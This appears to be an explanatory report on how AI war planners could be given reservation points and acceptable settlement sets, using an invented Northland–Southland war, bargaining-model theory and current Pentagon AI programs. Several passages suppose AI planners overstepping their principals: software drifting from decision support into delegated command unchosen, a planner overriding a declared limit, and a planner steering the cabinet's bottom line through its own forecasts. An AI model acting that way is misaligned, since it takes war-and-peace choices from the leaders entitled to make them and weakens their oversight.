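# Specifying reservation points and acceptable settlement sets for AI war planners

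## What an AI war planner would need to know about ending a war

A reservation point is the worst deal that a party to a negotiation would accept before walking away. For a house buyer, it is usually a price. For a government at war, the deal covers things like territory, security guarantees and prisoners, and walking away means continuing to fight. An AI war planner is an AI system that proposes or directs military campaigns in pursuit of a government's political aims. It would need some version of the government's reservation point, because those aims include the terms on which the war may end. Leaders may not supply it, because some keep their bottom line secret, some have never worked it out, and some leave it vague on purpose.

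### Northland and Southland

In this section's invented example, two neighbours, Northland and Southland, are fighting over a province. Only Northland has an AI war planner. A settlement is a complete package of terms that would end the war, covering every issue in dispute. At first the only issue is Northland's share of the province, which runs from 0 (Southland keeps everything) to 100. The example later adds a security guarantee and the return of prisoners, which make the problem much more complicated.

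Northland's president and cabinet are the planner's principal, the people on whose behalf it acts. Suppose they would accept a share of 40 but would keep fighting rather than accept 39. Then 40 is Northland's reservation point, or "bottom line". It depends on Northland's no-agreement alternative, which is what a side expects if talks fail. For a house buyer, that is the next house. In war, it is the expected result of fighting on, minus the lives, money and other resources the war would use up.

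Northland's acceptable settlement set, meaning all the settlements it would accept, contains every share from 40 to 100. One number is enough to describe the set when there is a single issue. With three issues, the cabinet would have to describe it by rules or by a list, since a share of 50 without the prisoners might be worse for Northland than 42 with them. Southland has a bottom line too, and the settlements that both sides prefer to continued fighting make up the zone of agreement. If this zone is empty, even skilled negotiators won't reach a deal until something changes one side's view of the war.

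A reservation point is also easy to misread as a goal. Northland would accept 40 but would like 100. A planner that took 40 as its target might steer the war towards a settlement of 40 when Southland would have conceded 60.

### Why the plan depends on the ending

Military staffs already have to judge whether an operation is worth carrying out. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) lists "acceptability" among the criteria for reviewing a plan. To meet it, the proposed action has to be proportional, lawful, militarily and politically supportable, and "worth the cost". A separate criterion, "adequacy", covers whether the plan can accomplish the mission and complies with the planning guidance. Judging whether an operation is "worth the cost" requires knowing what it would change about the way the war ends and how much the leaders care about that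 change.

Suppose Northland's planner finds a river crossing that the army could seize in two weeks. It forecasts that holding the crossing would raise the eventual settlement from 50 to 55, and that the assault would kill 900 Northland soldiers. The assault is worthwhile if the cabinet regards those deaths as equivalent to losing 3 points of the province, but not if it regards them as equivalent to losing 8. Intelligence reports can support the casualty forecast and perhaps, with much less confidence, the five-point gain. They can't establish how the cabinet weighs soldiers' lives against territory.

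Whether to stop also depends on Northland's bottom line, even when the map, the forces and the offer are the same. Southland offers 45. If Northland's bottom line is 40, the offer is better than war, and more fighting is justified only if it would improve on 45 by enough to outweigh what Northland would lose by fighting. If the bottom line is 50, the offer is worse than fighting on, and Monday's offensive goes ahead.

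A planner without a reservation point needs some other rule for when to stop fighting. The natural default is to keep improving the military position, which is probably a bad rule because there is nearly always one more crossing worth taking if the calculation gives no value to ending the war. Some operations also destroy the means of reaching a settlement. A planner that scores only military effect may rate a ministry as an excellent target, even though its officials are the people who would sign an agreement and make their own army obey it.

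### What military planning AI does now

No system that the US military publicly describes is an AI war planner in the full sense. The American programs are, at least on paper, decision support, in which software prepares information or options and a human commander chooses. Under delegated command, the software would itself issue orders within limits set by humans.

The main policy document is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a January 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launches seven "pace-setting projects". The project closest to war planning is Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding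 a target to striking it). The department announced the network on 25 June, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. In the launch release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They add that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. The office in charge has since been renamed the "Super Intelligence Office", but its mission and programs have not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

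Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, whose Maven Smart System merges separate data streams for commanders and speeds up targeting. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, largely because of the war against Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In that war, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

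Thunderforge, a program of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is closer to what planners would call planning. US commands for the Pacific and Europe use its agents to plan missions and to build simulations, which used to take specialist programmers weeks and now takes hours. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a finding that planning teams with such tools completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work that was as good or better. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from an item about a promotional eBook by Scale AI, which sells these tools, and the organisation that ran the test is not named. Mission analysis is also the stage at which a staff works out what its orders require, so doing it faster helps only if somebody has already decided what the war is meant to achieve.

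None of these public documents describes a system that takes political settlement terms as an input. The January strategy doesn't discuss war aims or peace terms. It comes closest to discussing bargaining in a single line on Project Grant, an effort to turn deterrence into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", though it is unclear what that means. The strategy also refers to classified annexes, so the lack of a public description is only weak evidence that no such system exists.

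Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has pointed to a different gap. At the September conference that Harper covered, he said that the department had underestimated how long past wars would last and now wants to join up its supply data to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. That would help a planner forecast the no-agreement alternative, because it would improve estimates of how long a war will run and what it will consume. But the planner would also need to know how much fighting and loss the leaders would accept for a given piece of territory, and supply data has no bearing on that.

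An AI war planner needs to know what would count as an acceptable end to the war even if a human makes every decision. The commander knows what the war is for and can reject options that don't serve it, which helps, but can choose only among the options the software puts forward. If the software selects those options by a criterion that leaves out how the war should end, they won't reflect it either. Close supervision of the agents may also be hard to sustain. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the program concedes that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. Official policy is still to move quickly, and the Department of War strategy includes the judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under these conditions,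 decision support could move some way towards delegated command without anyone having chosen it.

### How human staffs learn when to stop

Human planners have long faced the same question, and US joint doctrine has a vocabulary for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page calls Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, the keystone document for joint planning. Two of the doctrine's terms matter here.

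Termination criteria are the standards, approved by the President or the Secretary of Defense, that must be met before a military operation can end. An end state is the set of conditions that amounts to achieving the commander's objectives. Doctrine distinguishes the military end state from the wider national one. The military end state is normally the point after which the President no longer needs armed force as the main means of achieving the remaining national goals. These definitions were current around 2020, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page lists a newer dictionary, dated December 2025, so the wording may have changed. The page also states that doctrine is official advice and that the commander's judgment comes first.

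In Northland, the termination criteria might be that Southland's artillery is out of range of the provincial capital and that Northland's troops hold the two main border crossings. A staff can plan backwards from these criteria to work out which ground to take and in what order, and can tell when the criteria have been met.

A planner given only termination criteria and an end state cannot evaluate a disappointing offer. Suppose Northland holds one crossing, the artillery is still in range, and Southland proposes a ceasefire and a share of 45. The criteria are unmet, so on a literal reading the war goes on, yet Northland's cabinet might gladly take 45. Termination criteria and end states describe success, not the least that the leaders would accept, which is their reservation point. A plan can have complete termination criteria but no reservation point, which is usually more embarrassing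 to write down.

Human staffs manage because they don't rely on the written guidance alone. Officers talk to the people who wrote it and hear what the president has said informally. When an offer arrives that nobody planned for, they make a referral, which means sending the decision back up the chain to the principal. An AI planner could make referrals too, but it would have to know which offers justify one. A planner that refers every offer makes none of these decisions itself and saves nobody any time.

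### Secret, unformed and ambiguous bottom lines

Northland's leaders could try to tell the planner more than a staff usually gets in writing. They could give it a stated value, which is a number such as a minimum share of 40. They could give it a ranked outcome list, which orders possible endings by preference but doesn't show how much better one is than the next. Or they could let the planner build learned preferences, a model of what they want that it infers from their statements, past choices and answers to comparison questions. How well any of these works depends on why the guidance lacked a bottom line.

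The reservation point may be secret. Suppose the president has settled on 40 and told only two people, because Southland would never offer 41 if it found out. Telling the planner the number takes one sentence, but then people with access to the planner's memory might read it, and the enemy might infer it by watching the plans unfold.

An unformed bottom line is a different problem, which better security does not solve. The cabinet has discussed 70 and 60, but no minister has ever mentioned 45, and nobody has a bottom line in mind. If the planner insists on a number, the president will probably give one, and may give another next week in answer to a slightly different question. A planner that took the first answer as a settled limit would be fighting a war based on a number the president made up when asked.

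The bottom line may also be ambiguous. Northland's coalition has agreed to fight for "a just settlement in the province". One party takes that to mean at least 60, the other would accept 35, and both can stay in the government because they have never had to compare their figures. Entering a minimum share on a form would force them to make the choice that the vague wording was meant to postpone, which could bring down the government.

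These cases would look different if someone could question the leaders with no risk of a leak. A president with a secret bottom line would answer at once, while one with an unformed bottom line would have to start thinking. A coalition with an ambiguous bottom line would change the subject, or its members would give different answers. The planner sees the same empty field in all three cases, but the remedy for one can do harm in another. Pressing for a number makes sense if the number is secret and the channel is safe, but if the number is unformed, the answer will be falsely precise. A government can also be in more than one of these conditions at once. Northland's president might have a firm, secret minimum share, have no view yet on what a security guarantee would be worth, and have made a deliberately vague promise to the prisoners' families.

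## Reservation points and the zone of agreement in the bargaining model of war

The bargaining model of war gives political scientists a standard way to calculate the worst settlement a government should accept. It treats war as a failure to reach a settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that, in widely used textbooks, the model has displaced the older view that a state fights because the prize is worth the losses.

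The political scientist Fearon (1995) gave the model its best-known form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He started from the puzzle that if a war ends with Northland holding 60% of the disputed province, both governments would have done better to agree on that division at the start and keep their soldiers alive. Both know beforehand that fighting has costs, so an explanation of the war has to show why they couldn't find a settlement that was better for both, as well as why each side thought the war worth its costs.

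### Calculating Northland's bottom line

Fearon's model represents war as a costly lottery. The winner takes its favourite outcome, and both sides bear the costs of fighting. Let p be the probability that Northland wins, and c_N and c_S the costs of war to Northland and Southland. These costs are in points of the province, so a cost of 10 means that Northland's cabinet dislikes the expected deaths, spending and damage as much as losing 10 points of territory. Suppose p is 60%, c_N is 10 and c_S is 15.

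If Northland fights, it has a 60% chance of getting all 100 points and a 40% chance of getting none, which averages out at 60. Subtracting the cost of 10 leaves 50. A settlement that gives Northland 50 is exactly as good as war, and anything higher is better, so its reservation point is p − c_N, or 50. (The earlier figure of 40 was simply an assumption. With this forecast, a bottom line of 40 would imply costs of 20.)

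Southland has a 40% chance of keeping the whole province. That is worth 40 points on average, or 25 after subtracting its costs of 15. It will therefore accept any settlement that leaves it at least 25, which means conceding a share of up to 75 to Northland. In symbols, Southland concedes up to p + c_S. If x is Northland's share, the zone of agreement is:

p − c_N < x < p + c_S, or 50 < x < 75

At exactly 50 Northland doesn't care whether it settles or fights, and at exactly 75 the same is true of Southland.

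The zone is 25 points wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. The forecast affects only the zone's position. If Northland's chance of winning rises to 80%, the zone moves to between 70 and 95 but stays the same width. This is why Lake and Wan say that in this theory power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war.

As with the river crossing, a casualty forecast alone can't determine the cost terms. Fearon defines a side's costs relative to what it could gain, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs in the model even if neither expects much damage. If a cabinet weighed the same expected losses as 30 points instead of 10, its bottom line would fall from 50 to 30. If the discovery of a gas field doubled the province's value, losses that used to equal 10 points would equal 5, and the bottom line would rise from 50 to 55.

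Fearon was writing about whether to start a war, but Northland and Southland are already in one. The formula still works if p is the chance of winning from now on and the costs are those still to come. Past deaths don't enter the calculation, since no settlement can undo them.

"Winning" is harder to define. The student notes in Wikisum's *Wagner* quote the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, who argued in 2000 that the lottery can represent two things. It may be a fight that goes on until one side can't resist any longer. Or, if the two sides keep bargaining while they fight, it may be what each side expects to get from an eventual settlement and to suffer before reaching it. Wagner complained that models without wartime bargaining are irrelevant to historical wars. If he is right, Northland's 60 is better read as the share it expects to end up with after more fighting and talks. The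 arithmetic doesn't change, but the forecast gets harder because today's bottom line depends on a guess about what both governments will accept in six months.

### When the zone shrinks or disappears

So far both governments have put Northland's chance of winning at 60%. Suppose Southland's generals put Northland's chance at 30% instead. Southland would then concede no more than 45, while Northland would still insist on at least 50, so the zone is empty. Each percentage point of combined over-optimism narrows the zone by one point. Once the gap between the estimates exceeds the two sides' combined costs, which are 25 here, no settlement is acceptable to both. If both sides are pessimistic about their own chances, the zone widens.

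Fearon makes the same point with money. Two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. At even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives them at least $31 each. If each is certain of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both players that much.

His historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the two governments' estimates of Russia's chances differed by 45 percentage points. In the simple model, a zone of agreement would then have existed only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting exceeded 45% of the value of what they were fighting over.

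Fearon doesn't think that disagreement about p fully explains war. Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they could in principle settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. They don't, because each can gain by bluffing or withholding information. He also allows that analysts with identical information might judge a complicated war differently, though he counts that as a limit on their rationality. The distinction hardly matters for planning software, because two AI planners that learned from different past wars could easily disagree about p by 25 percentage points for the same war.

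The calculation also assumes that leaders are neutral about risk, so a certain 60 points is worth as much to them as a 60% chance of 100. Fearon's result also allows for risk-averse leaders, and risk aversion widens the zone. In the table below, the chance of a Northland victory stays at 60% and the costs stay at 10% and 15% of the value of the whole province. Only the value leaders place on having part of the province changes.

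| Leaders' attitude to risk | Value of holding a fraction s of the province | Northland accepts from | Southland concedes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | √s | 25 | 94 |
| Neutral | s | 50 | 75 |
| Drawn to risk | s² | 71 | 50 |

In every row, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to Northland. A risk-averse cabinet gets that much value from a quarter of the province, since √0.25 is 0.5, so its bottom line is 25. A risk-seeking cabinet needs 71, because 0.71² is about 0.5. If both governments are risk-seeking, there is no zone of agreement. Fearon compares such leaders to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. But the upper rows of the table also pose a problem for a planner, because a risk-averse cabinet and a risk-neutral one can share the same forecast and the same costs and have bottom lines 25 points apart.

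Finally, Northland and Southland can divide the province anywhere they like. If the whole province had to go to one side, the only possible shares would be 0 and 100, and neither lies between 50 and 75. Fearon thinks governments can usually get around this with payments or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem* and argues that when war is costly, some settlement is always better for both sides than fighting, even if the stakes are indivisible or the leaders like risk. The two governments could draw lots for the province, with a 60% chance for Northland. Each would have the same chance of winning it as in a war, without the cost of fighting. But the loser would still have an army and could refuse to hand anything over. Powell compares this to arbitration between companies, which is of little use if the losing party can ignore the ruling.

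The same doubt applies to ordinary settlements. Suppose Southland offers 60, but Northland's cabinet sees a one-in-three chance that Southland will rearm and take back everything. The offer is then worth only 40 to Northland, less than the 50 it expects from war. Powell cites the war that began in 1939 as one that better information would not have prevented. Britain made concessions for much of the 1930s in the hope of satisfying Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly sure that nothing they were willing to concede would be enough, and learning this about his bottom line made war more likely. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

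### Which settlement inside the zone

Both 51 and 74 lie inside the original zone, but Northland gains 1 point over fighting at 51 and 24 points at 74. The zone shows which settlements are possible, but which one the two sides reach depends partly on who can make the final offer. In Fearon's simplest version, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows exactly what the other will tolerate. Northland would therefore demand 75 and get it, while the settlement would be 50 if Southland made the demand.

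Economists have ways of choosing a point in between. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the point that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. Here that point is 62.5. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, the sides take turns making offers, and the side that loses less by waiting gets the larger gain.

Even a wide zone doesn't guarantee a settlement. Suppose Northland can make one demand and thinks Southland's costs of war are equally likely to be 5 or 25. Southland would concede up to 65 in the first case and 85 in the second. A demand for 65 will succeed either way. A demand for 85 will succeed half the time and otherwise lead to more war, which is worth 50 to Northland, so on average it yields 67.5. If Northland cares only about the average, it will demand 85 and accept an even chance of continued fighting, although a zone exists in both cases. As Fearon shows, this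 can happen even when the two sides agree completely about who would win. It can also happen when the planner knows its own government's bottom line exactly, because the gamble is about Southland's.

### Resistance points, reservation prices and the best alternative

People who studied pay disputes and business deals had already developed much of the same structure. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Richard Walton and Robert McKersie gave each side in a wage negotiation a target, which it hopes to reach, and a resistance point, beyond which it would rather have no agreement. A strike corresponds to war, since both the union and the employer lose something in it. Walton and McKersie thought their framework extended beyond the workplace, and contributors to Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club* note that one chapter applies it to the Cuban missile crisis. The framework also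 covers bargaining within each side, so a union's resistance point may itself result from argument among its members.

Walton and McKersie assumed that negotiators know what they value before talks begin. They used subjective expected utility, in which a negotiator weights the value of each outcome by how likely it seems. The calculation of Northland's 50 works the same way. Cohen's *Labor Theory of Negotiation* contrasts their assumption with the view of Mary Parker Follett, an earlier theorist on whom they drew. Follett thought that values emerge from what people do together, and called them "eventual things". If she was right, the cabinet may not yet have formed the values that a planner needs from it before talks begin.

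Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) did much to establish the term "reservation price" in this field. The business site Think Insights also credits the book with introducing the zone of agreement. "Reservation point" is the better term for a war because much of what the two sides are fighting over has no price.

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) drew attention to the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, from which this report's "no-agreement alternative" derives. A BATNA is a course of action, and a reservation point is the settlement exactly as good as taking it. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, traces the idea of a BATNA to the "threat" or "disagreement" points of game theory. MIT's Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, allows the distance between two reservation points to be negative. If Southland will concede at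 most 45 and Northland insists on at least 50, the distance is −5.

The result of fighting on depends heavily on what the enemy does, so the popular description of a BATNA as the best you can do without the other side suits a house buyer but not a government at war. Sebenius recommends thinking through everything that would follow from saying no, which may include more negotiation with the same people. The minimum acceptable deal should be worth at least as much as that whole course of events. If Northland rejects 45, the likely result may be another winter of fighting and then new talks, rather than a march on Southland's capital. This is close to Wagner's account, in which bargaining continues during a war.

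On this view, negotiators have to work out their own bottom line. Korobkin (2000), in *A Positive Theory of Legal Negotiation*, calls the research a negotiator does to set and adjust a reservation point "internal" preparation. A government with an AI war planner would probably delegate much of that research to it.

### The planner's forecast and the cabinet's bottom line

The planner needs Northland's bottom line to judge whether an offensive is worthwhile. But the cabinet needs a forecast of the war to work out that bottom line, and the planner may be its best source of forecasts. If the planner supplies the forecast, it helps to set the bottom line that the cabinet is supposed to give it.

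Suppose Southland offers 55. When the planner estimates Northland's chance of winning at 60%, Northland's bottom line is 50, so it can accept the offer. After a successful week at the front, the planner raises its estimate to 70%. The bottom line rises to 60 and Northland rejects the offer, so the war continues, even though the ministers value land and lives exactly as they did before and nobody has asked them to reconsider those values.

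That is the right result if the new estimate is correct. If the true figure is still 60% and Southland knows it, Southland will concede no more than 75. Each point of overconfidence in the planner's forecast then shrinks the zone by one point, and an error of more than 25 points eliminates it. Underestimating Northland's costs also shrinks the zone. A planner that forecast half the true losses would cut Northland's estimated costs from 10 to 5 and raise its bottom line to 55.

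Tuck, in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, stresses that the decision to continue a war depends on expectations about the future, which no one can verify. Progress so far is a poor guide, since the United States won most of its battles in Vietnam and still lost the war. Even the outcome of a war wouldn't settle whether a forecast was right, because a planner that gave Northland a 60% chance of winning isn't proved wrong if Northland loses.

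The cabinet can at least keep the planner's contribution separate from its own. It could take the chance of victory and the expected casualties from the planner, preferably alongside a forecast from a human intelligence staff, and decide for itself how many points of territory those casualties are worth and how much risk to run. The forecast would still move the reservation point, but ministers could see when and by how much. Keeping the parts separate also prevents double counting. A planner given only the number 50 might subtract another 10 for the costs of war, which the 50 already includes, and settle for 40.

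The reservation point also depends on whose costs the formula counts. The model treats Northland as a single actor, and Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Lake and Wan describe newer research on individual leaders' incentives. Northland as a country might do best to accept anything above 50, while a president who expects to lose office over a disappointing peace holds out for 65. If the planner gets its values from the president, it will probably choose war over any settlement below 65.

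### Calculated and declared bottom lines

The bottom lines in this model so far are calculated from a forecast, costs and values, and should change when any of these does. Leaders can also declare a bottom line as a political commitment, which they don't intend to revise when the forecast changes.

Suppose Northland's president has promised parliament never to sign for less than 60. While Northland's chance of winning is 60%, the promise rules out settlements between 50 and 60 but still allows those from 60 up to Southland's maximum of 75. If the chance falls to 40%, Northland's calculated bottom line drops to 30 and Southland's maximum drops to 55. The promise then rules out every settlement Southland would accept.

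Tuck helps explain why leaders make such commitments. He distinguishes issue-based wars, over tangible things such as land, from value-based wars, in which the parties think more about the importance of the goal than about its cost. A war can change from one kind to the other. Politicians may build up the symbolic importance of a territory, and a society that has suffered heavy losses tends to expect more from the peace to justify them. Past deaths can therefore raise the bottom line in Tuck's account, although they have no effect on it in the formula.

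A defender of the bargaining model could reply that a commitment is just a very strong preference, which the formula can handle. This is true, but the preference would have to be extreme. If no forecast could change the president's limit of 60, Northland would have to prefer war to a share of 59 even when it had no chance of winning and fighting on would mean more deaths. Field Marshal Hindenburg took roughly this position in 1918, when he argued that defeat would leave Germany no worse off than accepting the terms available. Most declared limits would probably fail this test. A president who refuses 59 while the army is advancing may well take 45 when it is collapsing, in which case the limit was a calculated one all along, or a bargaining position.

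A planner should probably not override a declared limit because its forecast has changed, provided that it keeps reporting what the cabinet gives up by holding to the limit. The forecast may be badly wrong, and it isn't the planner's place to decide what a promise to parliament is worth. The argument for overriding the limit is that fixed aims can keep a hopeless war going. Tuck points out that by the middle of 1944 Germany clearly could not win, yet it did not surrender until May 1945. When the chance of winning has fallen to 40% and Southland is offering 45, the planner should tell the cabinet that it is turning down 45 in favour of a war worth 30, and let the cabinet decide whether to keep its promise.

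The planner has to know which of its limits are declared and which are calculated, and it can't tell from a bare "60" in its instructions. If it recalculates a declared limit, it may plan for a peace that the president has publicly ruled out. If it treats a calculated limit as fixed, the war may continue and more soldiers may die because the limit still relies on last month's forecast.

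## How reservation points change during a war, and who updates them

Northland's reservation point is p − c_N, its chance of winning minus its costs of fighting on. Both change during a war, so a reservation point calculated in March may be wrong by June. Capturing a bridge raises the chance of winning, and a shortage of shells raises the cost of fighting on. Leaders can also change what they are fighting for, as American leaders did during the 2026 war against Iran. Southland's reservation point changes too, often because of the same events, so news that looks good for peace may turn out to be neutral or bad.

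### Why a victory may not bring peace closer

Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, argued that even a big victory in battle won't necessarily produce a settlement. The loser will concede more, but the winner now expects more from fighting on and raises the minimum it will accept. An increase in one side's chance of winning the war may therefore leave a settlement no more likely than before.

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models a war as a series of battles over a fixed number of objectives, where a side that takes them all wins outright. The model shows how much a single battle can change a side's chance of total victory. Suppose there are ten objectives, Northland holds six, and each battle is an even contest. Northland's chance of taking all ten is 60%, because with even battles the chance of total victory equals the fraction of objectives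 already held. If Northland wins the next battle, it holds seven and its chance rises to 70%.

Both governments can see the map, so both raise p from 60 to 70. With costs still at 10 for Northland and 15 for Southland, the zone of agreement moves from 50–75 to 60–85 and stays 25 points wide. Slantchev's *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model* (2002) proves a related result. In his model, two sides with the same expectations settle at once, because the incentive to end a costly war always outweighs the winner's growing demands.

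The bargaining zone can disappear when the two sides draw different lessons from the battle. Northland's planner might conclude that its army is better than it had thought and wins 56% of its battles. With seven of the ten objectives, Northland would then have about a 90% chance of winning the war. Southland's generals might blame the weather and conclude that Northland wins only 48% of battles, which keeps their estimate of its chance of winning the war at about 60%. Northland then wants at least 80 and Southland will offer at most 75, so no settlement is acceptable to both. An 8-point disagreement about a typical battle becomes a 30-point disagreement about the whole war.

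Wittman also found that reducing the level of fighting can prolong a war. Suppose an informal truce along half the front halves the costs of continuing, to 5 for Northland and 7.5 for Southland. The zone shrinks from 25 points to 12.5, so a 15-point disagreement about who is winning, which previously still allowed a deal, now prevents one. The truce may still be worth having for the lives it saves, but a planner could be wrong to recommend it as a step towards peace.

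### How fighting and talking change estimates

If disagreement about strength keeps a war going, then learning should end it. Under Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once the two sides no longer learn anything from it about their prospects. If both put Northland's chance of winning at 60%, for example, they can settle without knowing who would have won. This may help explain why most wars end well before one army collapses.

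In his 2003 model, one side, here Northland, doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong. The two sides take turns making offers, and each rejection leads to another battle. Northland can therefore learn from both the battles and the opponent's behaviour in negotiations. Battles are noisy but hard to fake, while negotiating behaviour is more precise but easier to manipulate.

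Suppose Northland wins 70% of battles against a weak Southland, 50% against a moderately strong one and 30% against a very strong one, and at first considers the three equally likely. After Northland wins three of four battles, the chance that Southland is very strong is still 10% by Bayes' rule. More victories would reduce that chance but never to zero. Northland can learn more from a refusal. If only a weak Southland would accept an opening offer made before any fighting, a refusal immediately rules out weakness and leaves the other two possibilities at 50% each. If Northland then wins a battle, the chance that Southland is very strong falls to 38%.

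When both sides are patient enough, Slantchev's model has a solution with this pattern. A weak opponent accepts the first offer. A moderately strong one refuses, fights one battle and makes a counteroffer that Northland accepts. A very strong one makes a demand that it knows Northland will reject, because bearing the losses of another battle proves its strength, and then accepts Northland's next offer. Real governments can refuse to talk, but the model requires a side that rejects an offer to make one of its own, and Slantchev acknowledges that this is partly why the two sides settle so quickly.

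Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's *A Bargaining Model of War and Peace* (2002) adds the effect of supplies on bargaining. As Slantchev describes their model, an attacker unsure of the defender's strength makes all the offers, and a battle follows each refusal. Battles consume resources, and a state loses when its resources fall below a threshold. War can start because the attacker underestimates the defender, which then fights to show that it needn't concede so much. The attacker offers more as it learns that the defender is stronger than it thought. A battle can also change both sides' reservation points when neither learns anything, because one army has fewer shells left. Filson and Werner solved the model only for wars of at most two battles, so it is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting how long a war will last.

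These models seem to contradict Wittman, and Reiter noted the conflict in *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (2003). Slantchev answers that both effects operate together. Winning the latest battle raises the winner's demands, which is why armies often fight for a last advantage just before an armistice. But the same battle also reduces uncertainty, which can create a range of settlements both sides would accept where none existed before.

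### Evidence from two centuries of war

Min's *Words of War* (2025) uses daily data from 92 wars between states, from 1823 to 2003, to test how fighting and negotiation are related. Enemies were negotiating on only 17% of war days, and 52 of the 189 periods of talks ended in peace.

Min used an index of how lopsided the battles of the previous sixty days had been. In wars before 1945, each one-unit rise in the index made talks 15% more likely to begin and talks already under way 27% more likely to produce a settlement. In wars after 1945, a one-unit rise had no clear effect on whether talks began, but it more than doubled the chance that they produced a settlement, though this estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 18% more likely to about four times as likely. The balance of all battles since the war began predicted very little.

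This favours the learning models. If a winner's rising demands usually cancelled out the loser's concessions, lopsided fighting wouldn't make talks more successful. But the evidence is indirect, because Min could observe battles and settlements but not governments' reservation points. A losing side may have settled because it was running out of men, even though the two sides' estimates hadn't converged. The last sixty days are a guide to when leaders settle, but not necessarily the best guide to how a war will end, since leaders may overreact to recent news.

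Who called the talks also matters. Third parties brought about 49 of the 73 periods of negotiation in wars after 1945, compared with 27 of 116 in earlier wars. A day of talks that the enemies had sought themselves multiplied the odds of the war ending by nearly 12, compared with less than 3 for talks that outsiders had pressed on them. So Northland's planner shouldn't assume that Southland's bottom line has fallen just because its delegation attends talks.

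Failed talks can also affect the fighting, which makes the no-agreement alternative harder to forecast. Min compared the sixty days before and after each failed round and found that the fighting tended to shift in favour of the side attacked at the start of the war. The shift was largest after the first failed round, and randomly chosen dates showed no such effect. He argues that talks give the defender time to mobilise. Min cites Ukraine's refusal of a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire in October 2022, when Ukraine suspected that Russia wanted time to conscript and resupply. Russian sources later confirmed this suspicion.

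Suppose Northland started its war. It has a 60% chance of winning today but would have only 52% after a failed conference. Its bottom line at the conference should be 42, not 50, because if it refuses a deal there, it will fight on with the lower odds. A planner that assumed talks would not change those odds would set the bottom line 8 points too high.

### A fixed line or an updating rule

Northland's cabinet could give its planner a fixed rule that no settlement below 50 is acceptable. Or the cabinet could give the planner an updating rule, under which a settlement is acceptable if it is better than fighting on according to the planner's latest forecast, with casualties converted into points of territory at a rate the ministers have set.

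A fixed reservation point can become too low or too high as circumstances change. Min gives the example of an artist who wants at least $500 for a painting, to cover materials and time, but turns down $750 because she expects to find a client who will pay $1,000. If no such client appears, she may end up taking less than $500. An agent with a fixed instruction to accept $500 or more would sell for too little at first and later refuse the only offers available. Governments have the same problem. In 1847, the American envoy Nicholas Trist was negotiating with Mexico under instructions that the war had made outdated.

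The table applies both instructions to Northland. "Wrongly" means contrary to the formula when it uses the real chance of winning.

| Real chance of winning | Planner's forecast | Correct bottom line | Southland's offer | Fixed line of 50 | Updating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 35 | 45 | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts |
| 80% | 80% | 70 | 60 | Accepts, wrongly | Rejects |
| 60% | 80% | 50 | 60 | Accepts | Rejects, wrongly |

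The updating rule is better when the forecast is right, but in the bottom row an overconfident forecast makes Northland lose a settlement its ministers would have preferred to war.

Random error can also lead the planner to accept an offer it should refuse. Suppose the correct bottom line is 60, Southland's offer of 55 stays open for five days, and the planner's daily estimates of the bottom line scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. Each day, the estimate has a 31% chance of falling below 55. Because the planner can't take back an acceptance, one such estimate is enough to commit it to the settlement. If each day's error is independent, the chance of accepting within the five days is 84%. Real errors tend to persist from one day to the next, which would lower the figure, and averaging the week's estimates would help. But a planner that is allowed to accept at any time will tend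 to do so when its forecast is most pessimistic.

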